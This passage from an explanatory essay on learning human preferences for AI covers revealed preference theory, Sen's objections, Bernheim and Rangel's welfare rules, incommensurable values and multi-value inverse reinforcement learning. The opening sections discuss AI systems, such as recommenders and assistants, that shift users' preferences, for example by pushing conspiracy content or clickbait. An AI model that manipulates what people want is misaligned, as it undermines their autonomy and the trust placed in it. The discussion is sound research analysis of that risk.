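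Short planning horizons don't solve the problem either. They stop the machine from using slow forms of influence, but they also keep it from accounting for long-term harm. Clickbait, for example, raises satisfaction now but damages trust later, and a machine can account for that damage only if it plans far enough ahead.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It allows influence only if none of the selves the person might become would object. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that can't be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another. In Bob's case this leaves only inaction, since the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories would object to showing them.

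The mathematics doesn't determine which of Bob's two selves is right, even though his example looks like an easy case. With the labels swapped, the same numbers could describe an AI that talks a conspiracy theorist out of their beliefs, which many people would welcome. Choosing between objectives therefore requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate. Carroll and his co-authors already assume that the machine knows all the possible reward functions and how they change, so better inference wouldn't remove this difficulty.

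Updating the machine's model as the person changes helps in some ways. Tomašev and his co-authors simulate people whose assistants pull them towards the values they used to hold. If we ignore other people's influence and random variation, their equations imply that when circumstances drift steadily, a person with an assistant lags 1 + α/λ times as far behind as a person without one. Here α is the strength of the pull, and λ is the fraction of the gap between the assistant's model and the person that the assistant closes at each step. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the person is three times as far behind. A faster update shortens the lag, but an assistant that quickly adopts whatever it has just persuaded someone to want can't detect its own influence.

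Kanwal and Tran propose directly limiting how much a machine can change a person's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* compares how those preferences develop with the machine and under a baseline, then caps both the total difference and the change at any one step. Someone has to set the caps and choose the baseline. That may be feasible for a new film recommender, but it is much harder for an assistant that someone has used since childhood, because there is no record of what they would have wanted without it.

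## Whether choices show what matters to a person

If a person's preferences stay the same for years and an observer finds the reward function that best explains their actions, a machine could make choices for them by maximising that function. Those choices might not be good for the person, because a reward function that explains everything people do must also explain what they do out of duty, under pressure or by habit.

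In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) objected to the same step in economics. He observed that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up what they think should be done and describe what they actually choose. Sen thought that anyone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool". Inferring a reward function from someone's choices and then maximising it for their benefit ignores the same distinctions.

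### Preferences, beliefs and choices

A choice comes from a preference and a belief together, so it never reveals a preference on its own. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this argument in 2000, and Beck (2024) explains it with an example in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Someone who orders falafel because they want a vegetarian meal would order something else if they thought the falafel contained meat, even though their preference was the same. In another example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict badly, and a machine that acts on this conclusion will serve Sam more wasabi.

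Many philosophers reject the view, still common among economists, that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Johanna Thoma defends this view in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about a person's beliefs, but only to describe the options as that person sees them. The description should match what the person believes about each option and include any feature that would change their choice if they believed it was present. Economists can then treat preferences as a summary of choices and ignore what goes on in the person's head.

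Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, explains why it is useful to model choices alone. People choose in many ways, including by habit, on impulse and after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how each works. A model of choices can cover all of them, and researchers have even applied such models to rats and pigeons.

Her example is someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. Beck objects that an observer can't tell which features to include without knowing what motivates the person. An observer who has watched only on ordinary days has no reason to mention meetings. "Prefers coffee to tea" then fits every observed choice but wrongly predicts coffee before the meeting.

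A machine that has to act in new situations therefore needs more than a summary of past choices. Thoma's defence also concerns how economists should model and predict choices, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that people choose what is good for them.

### Duty and social rules

In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the apple he would have chosen.

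The complaint makes sense if the first boy would have taken the small apple only because he thought he should. An observer who often saw him do this would infer that he likes small apples, and a machine acting on that inference would keep giving them to him.

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, write that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People who act from sympathy feel better when someone else is better off, so helping also raises their own welfare. People who act from commitment do what they think is right even if they expect to be worse off. If the first boy would have enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large apple, the small one may have been better for him, but his choice would look the same whether or not he would have enjoyed it.

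Social rules can have the same effect. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who each care only about their own sentence may still not confess, because they follow a rule against informing on others. Both then get shorter sentences than if they had acted on their preferences, but an observer might infer that each cares about the other's sentence as much as their own.

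Hausman answers such cases with his definition of a preference, which Beck explains is a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including duty. On this definition the first boy does prefer to take the small apple, all things considered, and nobody chooses against their preferences. But the definition gives up the link between preference and welfare, because a ranking that includes duties doesn't show which apple the boy would enjoy more. A machine could follow the ranking out of respect for the boy's judgement, but not as a measure of how well off he is.

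### Pressure, poverty and addiction

Pressure from other people can hide what someone wants. In an essay on assistance games, Meaning Labs gives the example of a person who makes coffee to please their boss. A robot that sees only the coffee-making can't tell whether the person wants to drink coffee, wants the boss to drink it, or wants to stay on good terms with the boss. If the boss gives up coffee, a robot that made the wrong inference will keep making coffee.

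Poverty can limit a person's options and, over time, change their preferences. Suppose the library at the fork charges for entry and the person can't afford it, so they go to the café every day. As with the landslide that blocked a path, an observer who doesn't know about the charge will mistake a lack of options for a preference. But after some years the person may lose interest in books and keep going to the café even when the library becomes free. The observer would then be right that they prefer the café.

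*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to argue that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, sometimes in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A preference changed in this way is no better informed than the old one, and serving it could limit people to the little they have learned to want.

People also do things they themselves reject. Someone may sign up for treatment in the morning and drink when they pass a bar that evening. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, cite evidence that repeated use of an addictive substance damages the brain's ability to predict rewards from cues associated with that substance. They conclude that choices made near such cues rest on faulty information, so choices made elsewhere, such as signing up for treatment, are a better guide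 to the person's welfare.

### Counting only some choices

Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of addiction is part of their attempt to keep choice as the guide to welfare when people are inconsistent. They separate the options in each decision from the conditions of choosing, such as the timing, the default or the presentation of the options, and don't look for true preferences behind the choices. They count option x as better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

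This rule can't produce a circular ranking. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. A person offered all three would have to choose one of them. But they would never choose y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available, so they couldn't choose any of the three.

The rule leaves some options unranked. Suppose the person sets out for the vegetarian café but gives in to the doughnut shop on the way. Suppose also that they never choose a noodle bar when either of the others is open. The ranking depends on which choices count.

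| Choices that count | Vegetarian café or doughnuts? | Noodle bar |
|---|---|---|
| Those made at the start and those made at the shop door | Neither is better | Worse than both |
| Only those made at the start | Vegetarian café | Worse than both |
| Only those made at the shop door | Doughnuts | Worse than both |

If every choice counts, a machine can infer only that it should avoid the noodle bar. Bernheim and Rangel accept this limitation to avoid ever overruling the person. They prove that their method gives nearly the same answers as ordinary revealed preference when inconsistencies are small, meaning that every choice comes close to the best available one.

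Most inverse reinforcement learning models people as Boltzmann-rational, and such people don't meet this condition because they occasionally choose even very bad options. Over a long enough record, they choose each option at least once when every other is available, so the rule can't rank any option above another. At the fork, someone who goes to the library 73 percent of the time has not unambiguously chosen it over the café. To conclude that the library is better, the observer has to assume that the café visits are mistakes.

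Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car, so the analyst can look instead at what they do when they notice the traffic.

### Who decides which choices count

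The person's choices can't settle which of their choices should count. Suppose we ask the person at the start of the walk whether to count the choice they make there or the one they make at the shop door. They answer before temptation arises, so they judge the two choices from the same position in which they make the first. We could ask which of their answers to this question should count, but that would raise the same problem, as would every further question of this kind.

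Someone else therefore has to decide which choices count. In economics this is the analyst, and for an AI system it would be the designer or whoever sets the designer's rules. Bernheim and Rangel want the decision to rest on evidence of how the person processed information, such as a test of what they knew, their own admission of a mistake or a brain scan. Anyone who disagrees can include the disputed choices and check whether the conclusion changes. But disqualifying choices for faulty information, rather than for haste or social pressure, is a normative assumption that observation can't supply.

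The analyst has more to decide when few of a person's choices count as evidence of what matters to them. For young children and people with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is intact. A designer who thought that most adults choose badly could use the same method to replace nearly all of their choices with other people's.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends the approach with a strict limit on this power. We should presume that people's choices serve their desires, and anyone who wants to exclude a choice has to produce clear evidence of a mistake. Thoma takes a two-part test from Bernheim's later work:

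- The person misjudged what an option was or would lead to, despite having information that showed otherwise.
- They would have chosen a different available option if they had judged correctly.

The forgetful reader who walks to the library on Mondays, when it is closed, meets both conditions if the opening hours are on the door. So does a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who chooses a worse dessert over a mince pie because they don't realise that mince pies contain no meat.

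Many inconsistent choices involve no such mistake. Some customers in a cafeteria take whichever snack is at eye level, sometimes a healthy but expensive one and sometimes a cheap but unhealthy one. The economist Robert Sugden argues that such people have no hidden, consistent preference for an economist to discover. Thoma agrees, and argues that they care about health and price but haven't settled exactly how much each matters. Both choices are then reasonable, and neither snack is definitely better for them. Thoma's own choice of milk depends a lot on the coffee machine's default setting. A machine that chose the default and then learned from the resulting choices would partly be learning from its own decision.

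Another proposal is to serve the preferences people would have if they were fully informed. Thoma points out that someone who knew all publicly available information would no longer want to read and learn. A machine that followed this proposal might never take the person at the fork to the library, because a fully informed version of them would have no reason to go.

Thoma's position lets others correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but not their views about what is worth wanting. She leaves one objection to it open. If we defer to people out of respect for their right to run their own lives, it isn't clear why that right should protect only their mistakes about what is worth wanting.

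### Values without a common scale

The cafeteria customers might settle how to weigh health against price if they thought about it long enough. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values may have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option to the other, yet not consider them equally good.

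If the two countries were exactly equal in value, a slightly better job offer in one of them would settle the question, but for many people it would not. A reward function, however, gives each option a number, so either one is higher or both are equal. If they start out equal and the job offer adds 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the improved option 52.5 percent of the time. A machine that maximises the same reward function picks it every time, and so makes one of the largest decisions in someone's life based on a trivial difference.

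Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical studies that found such gaps in real people's preferences. They also object that a sum of rewards for separate steps can't easily express the wish to keep a promise. In an MDP, the observer would have to record in the state that the person made a promise.

One proposed model divides a decision into three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as they can, and then acts. Preferences result from the weighing, which may depend on the context. An observer who learns only a person's preferences in one context may therefore predict their choices badly in another.

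They don't reject reward functions altogether. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, so giving each option a single number may describe their preferences well enough. Many successful uses of inverse reinforcement learning, including route recommendations, involve choices of this kind.

For assistants that help with all parts of a person's life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different standard. Such a system should follow the norms of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good assistant would:

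- admit what it doesn't know about the person's preferences, and avoid carrying them over from one situation to another without good reason;
- help with hard choices by giving information, without claiming to know which option is best;
- put the person's values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict, and let those values develop without manipulating them;
- respect other people, for example by refusing to help someone harm them.

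Developers already do something like this when they train language models on human feedback. They usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it. These questions can have different answers. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should generate them.

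The proposal does not assume that one reward function captures everything that matters to a person, but much of the difficulty remains. People disagree about what a good assistant would do, and a majority can agree on norms that harm a minority. The rule against manipulation also depends on which ways of changing someone's preferences are legitimate, and that question is unsettled.

### Behaviour as evidence

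A good assistant also has to know what its user values, and much of the evidence for that is still what the user says and does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, although they object to making preferences the standard of success. They want assistants to learn each user's preferences and use them as data. Their position fits Stuart Russell's principle about learning preferences from behaviour, but not his principle that satisfying them should be a machine's only aim.

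A machine will act differently depending on whether it treats a person's choices as the definition of their preferences or as evidence of them. Suppose someone goes to the café every day but often says that they wish they read more. If choices define preferences, taking them to the café is right by definition. If choices are evidence, the machine has to weigh them against what the person says, and it has reason to find out whether the person goes to the café because the library charges a fee or because a friend insists. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* likewise recommends that economists consider models in which a choice can be evidence of something other than a preference for the chosen option.

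Some researchers have begun to infer several values at once. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward in an MDP with a list of rewards, one for each value. The observer starts with the names of the relevant values and uses behaviour and comparisons between trajectories to learn what each value means in practice, as a score for how well an action serves it, and how much weight each person gives it. The weighted sum of the scores then describes that person's choices.

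To see how the second part works, suppose the person at the fork cares about learning and company, with weights that add up to 1. The library scores 4 for learning and 0 for company, and the café scores 0 and 4. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 for each step, someone who goes to the library 73 percent of the time must value that walk at 1 more than the walk to the café. If w is the weight on learning, then

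(4w − 2) − (4(1 − w) − 1) = 1,

so w = 0.75. The library is worth 3 and the café 1, as under hypothesis L. The observer can now also estimate the worth of a place the person has never visited. A book club that scores 2 for learning and 4 for company would be worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

The calculation works because the two places serve different values. If the library scored 4 on both values and the café 0 on both, they would be worth 4 and 0 whatever the weights, and we could not tell from the person's choices which value mattered more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had a similar difficulty in one of their two simulated tests, where drivers choose routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The values were correlated, which made it harder to learn how much weight each driver gave them. In the other test, which simulates firefighters, the harder part was learning what the values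 meant.

This answers only part of the objection, because a weighted sum still assumes a fixed exchange rate between values. Someone who can't compare freedom with security has no such rate, but the method would assign one anyway. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a list of rewards can also show where a choice is hard. If a second café opens at the same distance and is just as sociable but has a shelf of books, it is as good as the first on one value and better on the other. A machine can recommend it over the first without knowing the weights. The library and the café are each better on one value, so in that case the machine can explain the difference and let the person choose.
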